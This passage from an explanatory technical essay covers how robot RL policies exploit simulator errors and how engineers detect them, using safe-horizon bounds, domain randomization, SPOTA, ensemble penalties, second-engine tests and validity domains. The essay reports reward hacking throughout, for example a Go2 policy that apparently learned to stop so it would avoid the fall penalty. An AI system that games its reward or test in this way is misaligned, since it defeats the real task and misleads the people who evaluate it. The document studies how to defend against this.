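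Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite list of policies and any true reward, there is a different, non-trivial reward that never reverses the true reward's rankings. The later paper adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also shows that no matching guarantee holds for models of the physics. Its counterexample has three policies: one earns the maximum reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one always falls in between. Every possible model ranks these three correctly, so the "different but safe" model that the guarantee would require does not exist. This gap in the theory poses no danger here, because no model can misrank these policies.

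### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a model's error can move a policy's score. That limit is needed to say how large an inversion can be. The model's error, δ, is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. If the real robot slips 3% of the time after some action and the model predicts 2%, the error for that state and action is 0.01.

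The lemma also uses the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter much to the discounted return. A discount factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps and 0.99 gives 100. Rewards lose weight gradually as they get further away, so with an effective horizon of 11 steps, a reward 11 steps away still counts for about 35% of its value.

The worst case is easy to picture. A robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright. In the simulator it never falls, so its return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals h. In reality it falls with probability δ at each step and earns nothing afterwards, which lowers its return to h / (1 + (h − 1)δ). The difference is

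B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

Lobel and Parr proved in 2024 that, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, any policy's return differs between the two worlds by at most B, so the simulator error e(π) lies between −B and B.

Now suppose an engineer tolerates inversions up to a size ε and worries only if the simulator prefers the wrong policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. The difference between the two policies' simulator errors equals the sum of these two margins, so it exceeds 2ε. But each error is at most B in size, so the difference can't exceed 2B. If B is no larger than ε, an inversion of this size is therefore impossible. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon with this guarantee:

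H(ε, δ) = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so a model error of 0.01 gives 1 + 1/0.1 = 11 steps. The example of the robot that falls over agrees with this, since its return is 11 in the simulator and 11/1.1 = 10 in reality, exactly 1 less. A controller that chooses 50 actions a second covers 11 steps in 0.22 seconds, less time than a person takes to make one walking step. To reach 101 steps, or about two seconds, the model error would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.0001. With the error still at 0.01 and a common discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows inversions of almost 50, when the highest possible return is 100.

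For every δ, some pair of worlds exactly reaches the guarantee, so no formula based on δ and h alone can give a stronger one. A particular simulator may do much better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares a three-state world with four models of it. The discount factor is 0.9, so the highest possible return is 10, and the policies differ only in how often they choose one of two actions.

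| How the model ranks policies | Model error δ | Largest actual inversion | Largest inversion the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Exactly as in the true world | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Some pairs reversed | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Some pairs reversed | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The model in the second row mixes the true probabilities with 30% pure chance. It is plainly wrong, yet it ranks all these policies correctly. The last two rows show that a model with a larger error can have a much smaller inversion, because the inversion depends on whether the error favours some policies over others.

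For real robots, the error measure is a bigger obstacle. It uses the error at the worst state and action, so one badly modelled contact sets δ for the whole simulator. It also ignores how far off a prediction is. If a deterministic simulator puts the parcel a tenth of a millimetre from where it really ends up, and the state records positions that finely, the simulator assigns all the probability to the wrong state and δ is 1. The safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is then two steps.

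The tolerance must also be below 1 to rule anything out. The parcel arm earns a single reward of 1 for a placed parcel, so no two policies' expected returns can differ by more than 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, or five percentage points of success, and a model error of 0.01, the safe horizon is 2.8 steps. A bound designed for tasks with one final reward could give a somewhat longer horizon, but hardly long enough to cover the several seconds it takes to put a parcel on a shelf.

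### Whether training finds the inversion

An inversion matters only if the search moves from the better policy towards the worse one. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies that score badly in training but would do very well in reality. They give the example of a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. Similarly, a simulator may underrate a good way of placing parcels, but if the search would never have tried it, the error doesn't affect the result.

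According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty rewards for nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five. In some studies, the true reward rose with the faulty one at first, then suddenly collapsed while the faulty one kept climbing, so an early check would have looked reassuring. A stronger search can also find exploits that weaker ones missed. Researchers had used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for years before Zhang and colleagues found a cartwheeling gait so much faster than earlier ones that it broke the simulator.

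Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The faulty reward must first be a reasonable target, meaning that it correlates with the true reward for some reference policy, such as the controller already in use. It is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse than the reference policy under the true reward.

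The same test can be applied to a simulator. Suppose the pressing policy has the highest simulated score of any policy and places 60% of parcels on the real shelf. If the warehouse's old controller placed 70%, optimizing in the simulator has made the arm worse, and the case counts as hacking. If the old controller placed 40%, the case doesn't count as hacking, even though the new policy relies on steel that gives way and its simulated score is 35 points too high.

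## How far randomized simulators and penalties help

Domain randomization trains a policy in many simulators instead of one, varying quantities such as mass, friction and delay so that the policy can't depend on any particular value. It works well enough that many walking robots are trained with it. But the varied simulators are usually copies of one program, so they share its errors.

### Why varying a parameter makes an exploit costly

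The simulator usually draws new parameter values at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end. Changing them more often causes problems, as Muratore and colleagues explain in their review of the method: if the cubes in a stack changed size at every time step, they would push into one another or lose contact. The policy normally doesn't receive the drawn values, so it has to learn behaviour that scores well on average across them.

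Suppose the parcel arm learns a new trick, shoving each parcel and letting it slide the last few centimetres. With friction fixed at one value, the parcel stops at the right depth 98% of the time, compared with 95% for the policy that squares parcels up. The engineers then vary the friction across versions of the simulator. The shove still works 98% of the time in a tenth of the versions, but only 20% in the rest, so its average falls to about 28%. Squaring up stays at 95%, so training now selects it.

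More generally, an exploit that gains g in the versions where it works and loses l in the others helps on average only if it works in more than a fraction l/(g + l) of the versions. Here g is 0.03 and l is 0.75, so the shove would have to work in over 96% of them. Raising the temperature in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game probably helped for a similar reason, since erratic fireballs are harder to manipulate.

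### Results on real robots

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained a two-wheeled robot in simulation to ride mountain-bike trails. In an unrandomized simulator, a policy trained without randomization or sensor noise survived about as often as the randomized policy and was almost as fast, at 2.6 metres per second instead of 2.7. On the physical robot, policies trained this way made the robot vibrate strongly and fall at once. With randomized policies, the robot made 79 runs on a real trail over four days. On one of those days, the median distance before a fall was 90 metres on the upper part of the trail and 74 on the lower, and the longest run overall covered 242 metres. The paper mentions the failure without randomization only in an appendix and gives no count of trials, but the difference on the physical robot is stark, and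 the simulated scores did not reveal it.

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained two policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. They varied the masses, limb lengths and centres of mass for both policies, but varied the friction for only one. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none of ten with the other. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the three falls had been distributed at random among the 20 trials, all three would have occurred with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. On carpet, the two policies behaved much alike.

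The difference was clearer in an indoor facility that imitates the lunar surface. A policy trained without any randomization walked well on flat ground there, but fell in nine of ten trials when crossing the side of a slope. That is unsurprising, since it had trained only on flat ground, but so had the policy with varied friction, which got across in some trials. A third policy, trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees, either crossed or stopped halfway and stood still. Naik and colleagues think it may have learned to stop to avoid the penalty for falling.

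Legged robots can also perform much harder tasks after randomized training. The policy in *REAL* (2026) learned to cross gaps, hurdles and slanted ramps in simulation, then ran on a real Go2 without further training.

Randomization has helped robot hands too. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2020) compared policies for turning a block in a physical Shadow hand. The best policies had trained with simulator parameters randomized over ranges that an algorithm adjusted during training. Policies trained with fixed ranges came second, and those trained with each main parameter fixed at its calibrated value came last.

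For robots that work from camera images, engineers often randomize the images as well. *VLK* (2026) trains humanoids to walk and handle objects. Varying the lighting and camera during training raised walking success from 41% to 90%, and varying the lighting alone raised it to 87%. Although *VLK* also shows the robot working in real rooms, these success rates come from simulation, where the tests also varied the lighting and camera.

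### Errors that every version shares

Sampling more versions of the simulator averages out only the errors that differ between them. An error shared by every version still affects both the training score and the score on held-out parameter values.

In the earlier normal example, with 1,000 candidates and errors as variable as real quality, the winner's score included 2.3 units of error. Suppose half of the error's variance is common to all versions of the simulator and half varies independently between them. Scoring every candidate on ten versions then cuts the winner's error to 1.4 units and raises its real quality from 2.3 to about 2.6. Even unlimited versions would leave 1.3 units of error, because adding versions can't remove the common part.

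The parcel arm's engineers might suspect the contact model and vary its stiffness. If the simulator treats contact as a spring, the overlap equals the pressing force divided by the stiffness. An exploit that needs 3 millimetres of overlap would then require 15 newtons at a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, and 60 newtons at a stiffness of 20. A policy that always presses with 60 newtons succeeds at every stiffness in that range, including values held out from training, so the arm has only learned to press harder.

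A range that extended to 2,000 newtons per millimetre would expose the trick, because it would then require 6,000 newtons, more than the arm can exert. But the engineers would need to know that their range was too soft, and very stiff contacts require shorter time steps to keep the simulation stable. No stiffness value would make the cardboard buckle if the equations treat it as a block.

*Physical AI* makes the same point about randomization ranges in general. Narrow ranges can miss real conditions, overly broad ones waste the policy's capacity, and neither covers contact effects that the simulator doesn't model. Switching between physics engines would help more, because the policy would have to work under several contact models. In 2018, Muratore and colleagues saw notable differences when they moved policies between the Vortex and Bullet engines. But engines also share weaknesses. The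 review by Muratore and colleagues cites a 2019 comparison of five engines with a real robot arm, which found that the engines reproduced the arm's own motion accurately but did worse when it interacted dynamically with objects.

Two recent projects ran into errors that their randomization had left out. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) varied foot friction, bounciness and body mass across 4,096 simulated copies of a four-legged robot, but still had serious trouble on the real one. It then added a neural network to model the motors. In *HuMBLE* (2026), humanoids trained with varied masses, joint friction and joint offsets kept their ankles too stiff. This caused no problem in simulation, but on real ground they often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. *HuMBLE* then added random bumps to the simulated floor. Both projects learned what to add from running the real robot.

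Randomization can sometimes compensate for a structural error. *CTBC* (2025) describes a wheeled two-legged robot whose designers knew that their simulator's contact physics was too simple. They varied friction from 0.2 to 1.6 and bounciness over its full range, 0 to 1, so that the policy would cope with impacts the simulator couldn't reproduce. Aljalbout and colleagues credit randomization with reducing every kind of reality gap. This is plausible when some combination of parameter values produces roughly the same motion as the missing physics would. But randomization gives no protection against an exploit that works under every combination.

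Wide ranges can also make a policy overcautious. A policy that must walk on both ice and rubber, but cannot detect which it is on, will tend to walk cautiously on both. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) reports that a method trained over a wide range became conservative on a two-legged robot carrying a 15-kilogram load.

The theory of domain randomization depends on a similar condition. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), the aim is to make the training distribution broad enough to contain the real world. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, for a finite or suitably smooth class of simulators, the policy's average loss per step compared with the best policy for the real system shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that the bound on this loss for a finite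 class grows with N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling the candidates makes it more than eight times looser. It instead studies fitting the distribution to recordings from the real system, which concentrates training on plausible values but still can't select physics that no candidate contains.

### SPOTA and what its bound covers

Muratore and colleagues introduced their SPOTA algorithm in 2018 and extended it in 2019. It estimates how much a policy still depends on the particular simulator versions it trained on, and continues until that dependence is small. With the settings in the 2019 paper, it works as follows:

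1. Draw five versions of the simulator at random and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh version and continue training a copy of the candidate on it. Do this 20 times to get 20 reference policies.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on the version that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. Subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
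4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average difference.
5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, repeat the process with more versions: ten for the candidate and two for each reference, then fifteen and three, and so on.

Each reference is compared with the candidate on the simulator version that the reference trained on, which favors the reference. The average difference therefore tends to overstate the optimality gap, which is how far the candidate falls short of the best policy for the whole distribution. This errs on the safe side if the references are good, but a mediocre reference makes the candidate look better than it is. When a reference scores worse than the candidate, SPOTA looks for another reference that does better on the same version, and counts the difference as zero if there is none.

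The bound comes from the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by resampling. SPOTA draws 1,000 new samples from the recorded differences, with repetition, and averages each one. If Ḡ is the original average and Q is the value that 5% of the resampled averages fall below, the bound is

2Ḡ − Q

For example, an average of 44 and a Q of 40 give a bound of 48, which would meet the threshold of 50 that the researchers chose for one task. In that task, a policy could earn at most 1 per time step for up to 2,000 steps.

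When SPOTA stops, the candidate's optimality gap is below the bound with a probability of about 95%. This guarantee covers only simulators drawn from the same distribution, and it doesn't establish how high the best policy's score is or whether any of the simulators resembles reality. Muratore and colleagues state that their method assumes the distribution covers the real system, which nobody can guarantee. If every version of the parcel arm's simulator rewards pressing, the candidate and all its references will press. The differences between their scores will be close to zero, and SPOTA will stop with a very low bound for a policy that places only 60% of real parcels.

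The assessment also uses four fifths of the simulated training data to train the references, leaving only a fifth for the policy that ends up on the robot.

The 2019 paper added the first tests on hardware. In one task, two motors tilt a plate to keep a ball at its centre. In the other, a motor drives a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. The researchers compared SPOTA with EPOpt, a randomization method that concentrates on the simulator versions where the policy does worst, and with ordinary training on a single nominal model built from the manufacturer's figures. All policies trained with sensor noise. Each policy made 40 four-second runs on the ball balancer, five from each of eight starting positions, and 10 eight-second runs on the cart-pole.

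The nominal policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials on the ball balancer and in every trial on the cart-pole. The randomized policies usually succeeded. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the ball balancer's friction differed from the nominal value. This would fit their simulated tests, in which the nominal policies were less robust to changes in friction, ball mass and delay. Testing a policy across varied parameters in the same simulator can therefore give a useful warning of this kind of error.

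The cart-pole also showed a limit of randomization. Every policy, including the randomized ones, had a larger gap on it. The researchers attribute this to the small plastic gear that drives the cart, which was badly worn. They had varied the gear's radius in training, but changing the radius can't reproduce the effect of worn teeth.

### Penalties where models disagree

When the simulator is itself learned from recordings, engineers can instead discourage the policy from going where the simulator is unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, gives the general form:

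r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r is the usual reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute u, researchers train an ensemble of networks on the same recordings. The networks make similar predictions where there is plenty of data but extrapolate differently elsewhere.

For example, suppose the parcel arm's world model was trained only on recordings of gentle placements. For a hard push, its five networks might predict that the parcel moves 0, 3, 5, 12 and 20 millimetres. The spread in these predictions lowers the reward, so the policy is less likely to learn to rely on whichever prediction is most favourable.

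Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made this idea popular. *MOPO* (2020) normally sets the penalty to the largest of the networks' uncertainty estimates for their own predictions, but it also tests a penalty based on disagreement between networks. Both penalties clearly beat training without one. *UNIQ* (2026) describes MOReL as giving the policy a very large penalty for entering a "HALT" region, which consists of states where the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold.

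If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm the model's error can do, the penalized score is a lower bound on real performance. But the true error is unknown, so MOPO has to use the ensemble's estimate instead, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that neural networks' uncertainty estimates are hard to get right even on familiar data, and that here they must also be accurate in states the new policy has moved to.

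An error that all the networks share doesn't appear in their disagreement at all. Write the prediction of network k as

f_k = truth + b + ε_k

where b is the shared error and ε_k is the network's own. The difference between two networks is ε_j − ε_k, so b cancels out. A typical ensemble has many possible sources of b. According to *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), its members usually have the same architecture, data and training objective, and differ only in their random starting weights. If all five networks learned from recordings of the soft-contact simulator, they would agree that a hard push slides the parcel in, and the penalty would be close to zero.

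*Wrong Together* (2026) measured shared error outside robotics, in AI models that simulate human users. It attributes 58% of the variance in their errors to a component that the models had in common. Disagreement between the models still helped distinguish valid estimates from invalid ones. For comparisons between two quantities, disagreement was higher for an invalid estimate than for a valid one about 87% of the time. For absolute levels, the figure was 16 percentage points lower. One would expect this gap if part of the shared error is the same on both sides of a comparison and cancels out. The shared component could be much larger or smaller in models of robots, but agreement between those models does not guarantee accuracy either.

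### Repairing the simulator with new data

Another approach is to find the simulator's errors and correct them. In a simple example from *Beyond Domain Randomization*, a learned model predicted stable walking for a policy that failed badly in the physics simulator the model was meant to imitate. After the model was trained on data from a more diverse set of policies, its predictions closely matched that simulator.

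Dann and colleagues choose the new data more deliberately. Their method builds on their result that a reinforcement learning algorithm can look for a simulator's worst errors if its reward is the size of the error. It repeats four steps:

1. A data-collecting policy acts in the real environment and records what happens.
2. A network called the critic learns to give different scores to the real next states and the simulated ones.
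3. The simulator learns to make predictions that reduce this difference.
4. The data-collecting policy learns to seek out states where the critic still finds a large difference.

The critic's scores may change only gradually between nearby states. With this restriction, the largest average difference the critic can achieve equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. Unlike the error measure behind the safe horizon, this distance is small when the predicted outcomes are close to the real ones but not identical.

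The fourth step is meant to make the data cover the states that policies might visit. Dann and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between any policy's simulated and real returns. The bound multiplies the average error on the data by a factor κ, which is at least 100 if some policy visits a state 100 times as often as it appears in the data. If the state never appears in the data, the bound gives no guarantee.

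The first experiments tested whether the method reduced errors in sensitive regions, such as those where a leg hits the ground or a joint reaches its limit. In five simulated tasks, prediction errors there fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with ordinary training on data that under-represented those regions. On the pendulum task, error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have rejected the better simulator.

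In a second experiment, each method learned a simulator from a million steps of experience in the target environment. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator and scored it in the target environment. Over five repetitions, policies trained in the critic-guided simulators averaged close to the best possible score in all four tasks. The comparison method collected data with a policy that sought high reward, and policies trained in its simulators failed in three of the four tasks. The two methods differed in both the data they collected and how they trained the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of data contributed.

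The target environment in these tests was the physics engine MuJoCo, so they don't show whether the method works with real friction and worn gears. At 50 steps a second, a million steps would take a physical robot about five and a half hours, not counting resets. During that time, the data-collecting policy would steer the robot towards whatever the simulator predicts least accurately, which for many robots would include falls and collisions.

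## What makes a test independent of the training simulator

A test can expose a simulator exploit only if it does not give the reward that the training simulator wrongly gave. A test is independent of the training simulator to the extent that its errors are not shared by the training simulator and were not accessible to the optimizer.

### Two conditions

Every test has errors of its own. Write a policy's expected score in a test as

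J_test(π) = J_real(π) + e_test(π)

The first condition is that nobody used J_test to train or select the policy. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) notes that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them if a search can exploit it.

The second condition is that the test does not tend to overrate the same policies as the training simulator. If both conditions hold, choosing a policy for its high simulated score does not favour policies with a high e_test, so the chosen policy's error in the test is, on average, no larger than any other policy's.

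In the earlier normal example, the best of 1,000 candidates had 2.3 units of error in the training simulator. Suppose the test's errors have the same spread, also average zero, and are unrelated to real quality. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors across policies, the winner's expected error in the test is 2.3ρ. The test is right on average when ρ is 0 and repeats the whole error when ρ is 1.

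With a correlation of 0.5, the winner scores about 1.15 units lower in the test than in training, but the test score is still about 1.15 units too high, so the drop is only half of the error in the training score. If the score hardly drops, either the simulator was accurate or the test shares its errors, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

A coin toss also satisfies both conditions, so independence is not enough. The test has to respond to real skill as well.

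### From changed parameters to the real robot

How independent a test is depends on the fault it is meant to expose. Suppose the parcel arm's engineers change the friction in the training simulator and run the policy again. This is a good test for a trick that needs one particular friction value, provided that training didn't already vary friction, but it barely tests the pressing policy because the contact code stays the same.

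A simulator built by another team shares less with the training simulator, since different people choose the equations, measure the parts and write the scoring code. Weather forecasters use this arrangement when one centre simulates the atmosphere and another runs the forecasts. But both teams may copy the same optimistic torque figure from a motor's data sheet, or leave out buckling cardboard because it is hard to simulate.

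Measurements of single components use real parts, so they share none of the simulator's physics. An engineer with a force gauge can push a real parcel against real steel with 15 newtons, the force that sank the simulated parcel 3 millimetres into the steel, and see that the real one doesn't sink in. This takes a few minutes and shows that the exploit depends on false physics. But the engineer has to think of measuring that contact at roughly the force the policy uses. Component measurements also don't show how the parts behave together, so they can expose a fault but can't give the policy's success rate.

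A trial on the real robot is the most independent test because it uses no simulated physics. But if it uses the same scoring rule as the simulator, the policy that hides the parcels' labels will pass this test too. The laboratory's robot and shelf may also differ from the customer's. Results on a real robot are noisy, so engineers need to run enough trials.

### What a second engine still shares

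Running the policy in a second physics engine takes much less work than building a new simulator. The second engine resolves contacts and advances the motion between time steps in its own way, so a policy that benefited from a peculiarity of the first engine's contact code will often lose that advantage.

The engineers usually carry the rest of the simulation over. According to *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025), Isaac Gym can import robots in standard formats such as URDF and MJCF. These are text files that list a robot's parts, their masses and the joints between them. Reusing one file saves work and also copies its mistakes. Here are some invented examples for the parcel arm:

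| Shared part | An error that both engines would repeat |
|---|---|
| Robot description file | The gripper weighs 1.4 kg in the file and 1.9 kg in reality |
| Motor model | Torque arrives at once, and the gears have no play |
| Rigid-body assumption | Cardboard never bends or buckles |
| Scoring code | A parcel counts as placed once it reaches the right depth |

Some real effects are missing from both physics engines. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) reports that commands took 18 to 30 milliseconds to reach the motors of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose policy chose 50 actions a second. The delay therefore lasted about one to one and a half actions. A physics engine doesn't include this delay unless someone adds it, so a policy that can't tolerate it might walk in both engines but fall when run on the real robot.

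Two engines can also have similar contact models. If the parcel arm were trained in another engine with soft contact, the pressing policy might well pass in MuJoCo. An engine that pushes overlapping bodies apart at once would be a better choice for testing this policy, even if it is less accurate in other ways.

Suppose again that one in ten policies relies on an exploit, and that 90% of skilled policies pass in a second engine. Suppose also that 60% of exploiting policies depend on the first engine's own code and pass 5% of the time, while the other 40% depend on parts both engines share and pass as often as skilled policies do. An exploiting policy then passes with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the probability of an exploit from 10% to about 4.6%, and a failure raises it to about 40%.

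Of the exploiting policies that pass in the second engine, 92% rely on parts it shares with the training simulator. If a third engine used the same robot file, motor model and scoring code, passing there too would lower the chance of an exploit only from 4.6% to 4.3%. The engineers would learn more by weighing the gripper to check its mass in the robot file.

### Training in Isaac Gym and checking in MuJoCo

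Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) built a second physics engine into *Humanoid-Gym*, their training system for humanoid robots. They trained walking policies in Isaac Gym, with 8,192 simulated environments running in parallel. During training, they varied friction (from 0.1 to 2.0), delays (up to 10 milliseconds), motor strength and payload. They then ran the finished policies in MuJoCo, the second engine, without further training, on flat ground and on uneven ground that differed greatly from the training terrain. Finally, they put the policies on two real robots, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall.

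The policies crossed both kinds of terrain in MuJoCo and walked on both robots. Gu and colleagues give no success rates or numbers of trials, so their results show that the sequence can work, but not how often a policy that passes in MuJoCo also succeeds on a robot.

PhysX, Isaac Gym's physics engine, separates a foot from the floor abruptly. A robot whose gait drew extra push from this would probably stumble in MuJoCo, so passing a test there is good evidence against that kind of exploit. It is much weaker evidence about anything both simulations might get wrong, such as the masses of the robot's parts or the way its ankles flex.

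Gu and colleagues switched engines and also tuned MuJoCo to the real robot. They moved the legs along a sine wave, both in MuJoCo and in reality, and adjusted the simulation until the joint movements were nearly identical. Since they tuned the simulation to this motion, the close match mainly shows that the tuning worked.

In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers plotted the movement of the left knee and left ankle during five seconds of walking at about half a metre per second. The MuJoCo curves were closer to the real ones than the Isaac Gym curves were. They conclude that researchers who have no robot can validate their policies in MuJoCo. The results support this for steady walking near that speed, but two joints at one speed are weak evidence that MuJoCo accurately simulates a stumble or a jump.

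If a policy works in Isaac Gym but falls in MuJoCo, the engineers learn only that the two simulators give different results. The policy may have exploited an error in Isaac Gym, or its gait may be sound but tolerate little change. MuJoCo may also be wrong, or someone may have made a mistake when moving the robot model between simulators, such as listing the joints in a different order. A failure is a reason to investigate before risking the robot, and a stronger one if the second simulator matched reality better in earlier comparisons, as MuJoCo did here.

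*From Language to Locomotion* cites *Humanoid-Gym* for the claim that MuJoCo is more realistic than Isaac Gym, and follows the same sequence with the Unitree G1. But Gu and colleagues had tuned a MuJoCo model of RobotEra's robots. Their finding applies to that tuned model, and a MuJoCo model of the G1 would need its own comparison with the physical G1. The later project also tested its policy on the physical robot.

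### When the held-out simulator joins the search

Engineers can destroy a second simulator's independence by using it to choose a policy, even if they never train in it. Suppose the parcel arm's engineers save 20 checkpoints, copies of the policy from different stages of training, and keep the one that scores best in the second simulator. Suppose also that all 20 place 60% of parcels on the real shelf, and that the second simulator's error varies between them with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If these errors are normal and average zero, the best of the 20 scores will be about 9.3 points too high. With 200 checkpoints, it will be about 13.7 points too high.

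The same happens if the engineers adjust the reward, retrain, look at the second simulator's score and adjust again. They are then using that score to select policies, even though no learning algorithm runs in the second simulator. The engineers search far less thoroughly than a training run does, so a few such choices weaken the test without making it worthless.

In *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2019) trained policies in one simulator, DART, and used a second, MuJoCo, to choose how the policies should move. Their network takes physical parameters such as friction as an extra input, and each setting of these parameters produces a different way of moving, which they call a strategy. A setting for low friction might produce a cautious walk, and one for high friction a more aggressive run. An evolutionary search then tried strategies in MuJoCo and kept the one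 with the highest return there.

This worked well for a simulated one-legged hopper when the network had five or ten parameters as inputs. Policies trained with ordinary randomization did not transfer well, even after further training on the same amount of MuJoCo data. With only two parameters, every method failed. So two respectable physics engines can differ enough that a policy trained with randomization in one fails in the other, although the experiment does not show which is closer to a real hopper.

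MuJoCo stood in for the real world in that study, so it made sense to choose the strategy by its MuJoCo score. But that score would not have been independent evidence of how a physical hopper would behave, because the researchers had already used it to choose the strategy. Their search adjusted at most ten numbers rather than all the weights of a network, so it was less able to find MuJoCo's faults.

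*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes a team that went further, for practical reasons. The team had checked a MuJoCo model against its robot and used that model as its validation simulator, but it preferred to develop new behaviours in IsaacLab, which has better tools for reinforcement learning. To get a behaviour onto the robot, the team trained a new policy in MuJoCo, rewarding it for imitating the motion learned in IsaacLab.

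The final policy has therefore trained in the team's own validation model, so another run there would be a same-simulator test. The imitation reward probably limits the risk of simulator exploits, since the policy gets the most reward by staying close to a given motion, but the first independent test of the finished policy is still on the robot.

Statisticians call the general problem adaptive reuse of test data. Suppose 101 programs answer a test set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Every program is right half the time on new questions, but by luck the best one scores about 54% on this test set. An analyst who sees only the 101 scores, and none of the correct answers, then reverses the answers of every program that scored below half and takes a majority vote on each question. The vote scores about 60% on the test set but still only 50% on new questions.

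*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a safeguard in which the analyst can access the test data only through a program. The program reports the training score unless the test score differs from it by more than a threshold, in which case it reports the test score with random noise added. Each answer then reveals little about the test data, so the analyst can ask many more questions before the answers become misleading.

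Their guarantee covers luck in the choice of test data, which is only part of the problem with a simulator. Suppose the engineers compare their 20 checkpoints on the same 100 scenes in the second simulator. Even if that simulator's physics were perfect, the score of a checkpoint with a true success rate of 60% would vary by about 4.9 points from luck, and the best of the 20 scores would be about nine points too high. The engineers can remove this bias by testing the winner again on new scenes, which take almost no effort to generate. The 9.3 points that came from errors in the second simulator's physics would remain, because every new scene uses the same physics.

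To keep a test independent, the engineers have to leave it out of every decision until the end. If the policy fails and they change it and run the test again, they have started using the test to search for a policy that passes. One repetition does little harm, but after 20 they have the same problem as with the 20 checkpoints.

### Verification, validation and the validity domain

Engineers who rely on simulations distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), verification means checking that a model meets its own specifications, while validation means finding out how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. If the parcel arm's simulator solves its equations for soft contact to six decimal places, it can pass verification and still misrepresent contact with steel. Repeating a run with smaller time steps is a form of verification.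 In a handbook on applying the standard, NASA (2026) warns that a numerical solution can converge without being accurate enough.

Validation always covers a limited range of conditions, called the validity domain. NASA's handbook calls it the domain of validation and defines it as the region of inputs for which the model's results compare favourably with a reference. The handbook calls a match at a single set of inputs "point validation". To establish a domain, engineers have to vary the inputs to both the model and the real test and compare the results each time.

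The handbook's example is a model that predicts how much current the International Space Station's solar arrays produce when other parts of the station shade them. Engineers found that its predictions matched video and measurements from orbit well. The Sun's position, an input to this model, does not depend on the model's errors. A robot policy's actions are also inputs to its simulator, but training moves them towards higher scores, even when those scores come from the simulator's errors.

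Engineers who validate a simulator on a set of reference motions have therefore validated it only near those motions. For example, training had led the failed ANYmal policies well outside the region where anyone had checked the learned models' predictions.

Engineers can measure how often a policy leaves the validity domain without any real trial. Let q be the share of simulated episodes that leave it. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the simulator is exactly right inside the domain. Then an episode that stays inside would have gone the same way in reality, and the simulator can misjudge only the others. For a success rate this gives

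|e(π)| ≤ q

Suppose the parcel arm's engineers have checked the contact model for forces up to 20 newtons. The policy that squares parcels up exceeds this limit in 2% of its simulated runs, so its 95% success rate in simulation implies a real rate between 93% and 97%. The pressing policy also scores 95% in simulation, but it exceeds the limit in 40% of its runs, so its real rate could be anything from 55% up. On the real shelf it succeeds 60% of the time. The logs therefore give the engineers good reason to trust the squaring policy's simulated score but not the pressing policy's.

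Real simulators are only roughly right inside their domain, and small errors add up over an episode, so the true range is wider. The engineers also have to describe the domain using the right quantities. If they had recorded only the arm's joint angles, both policies might have seemed to stay well inside the domain.

The validation data can also lose their independence. The handbook notes that engineers sometimes tune a model until it fits the validation data but does poorly elsewhere. It recommends tuning with one part of the data and keeping the rest to check the result. It also advises engineers to decide what counts as a good match before they start, so that they aren't tempted to loosen the standard after a disappointing result.

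### What standards and regulations ask for

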